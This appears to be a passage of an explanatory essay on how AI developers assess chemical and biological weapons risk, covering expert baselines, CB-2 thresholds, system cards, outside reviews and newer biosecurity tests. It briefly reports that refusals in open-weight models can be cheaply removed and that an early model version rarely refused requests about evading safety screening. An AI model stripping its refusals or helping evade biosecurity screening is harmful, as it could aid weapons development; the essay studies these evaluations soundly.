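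Adding safeguards as a precaution is defensible even when the evidence is far too weak to establish that the model is dangerous. Unneeded safeguards cost money and annoy some legitimate users, but leaving them off a dangerous model could lead to a great many deaths. It would be a mistake, though, to cite the precaution afterwards as proof that the model gives expert-level help.

A score below the experts' can also mislead. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a set of long-form questions on biological risk for which OpenAI puts the expert baseline at about 20%. The company's released models scored about 0% because they always refused to answer. Anyone can download these models' weights, and AISI notes that simple techniques can cheaply remove such refusals. The experts' 20-point lead therefore gives almost no reassurance.

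Anthropic gives expert scores less weight at its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of unofficial notes, explains that a model must perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to cross this threshold. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as the virologists on their own test, but Anthropic still concluded that it fell short because of weaknesses in its judgement. The model over-complicated its plans and couldn't reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. In a trial built around a catastrophic scenario, expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

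In *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its June 2026 system card, Anthropic again judges that its strongest model, Mythos 5, hasn't crossed CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It describes the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 as giving only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Both conclusions are about how much a model would help a particular kind of user, and neither depends on a percentile.

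Replacing test scores with expert judgement brings back the problem of small panels. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers note that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated design task, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They criticize Anthropic for not having an outside group check its conclusion.

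Newer tests try to avoid comparing models with human experts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory ones from November 2026. In one, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it develops new computational biology methods, which OpenAI scores partly by how well they predict data the model hasn't seen. The correct answers come from experiments and data, so a tired or badly matched panel of experts can't make these tests easier to pass. With only 21 results, though, chance will strongly affect scores on the first test.

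Ranking models against experts also does little to distinguish one leading model from the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes on its benchmarks and no distinct increase in biological capability. SecureBio considered its finding about refusals the most consequential. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused all of them.
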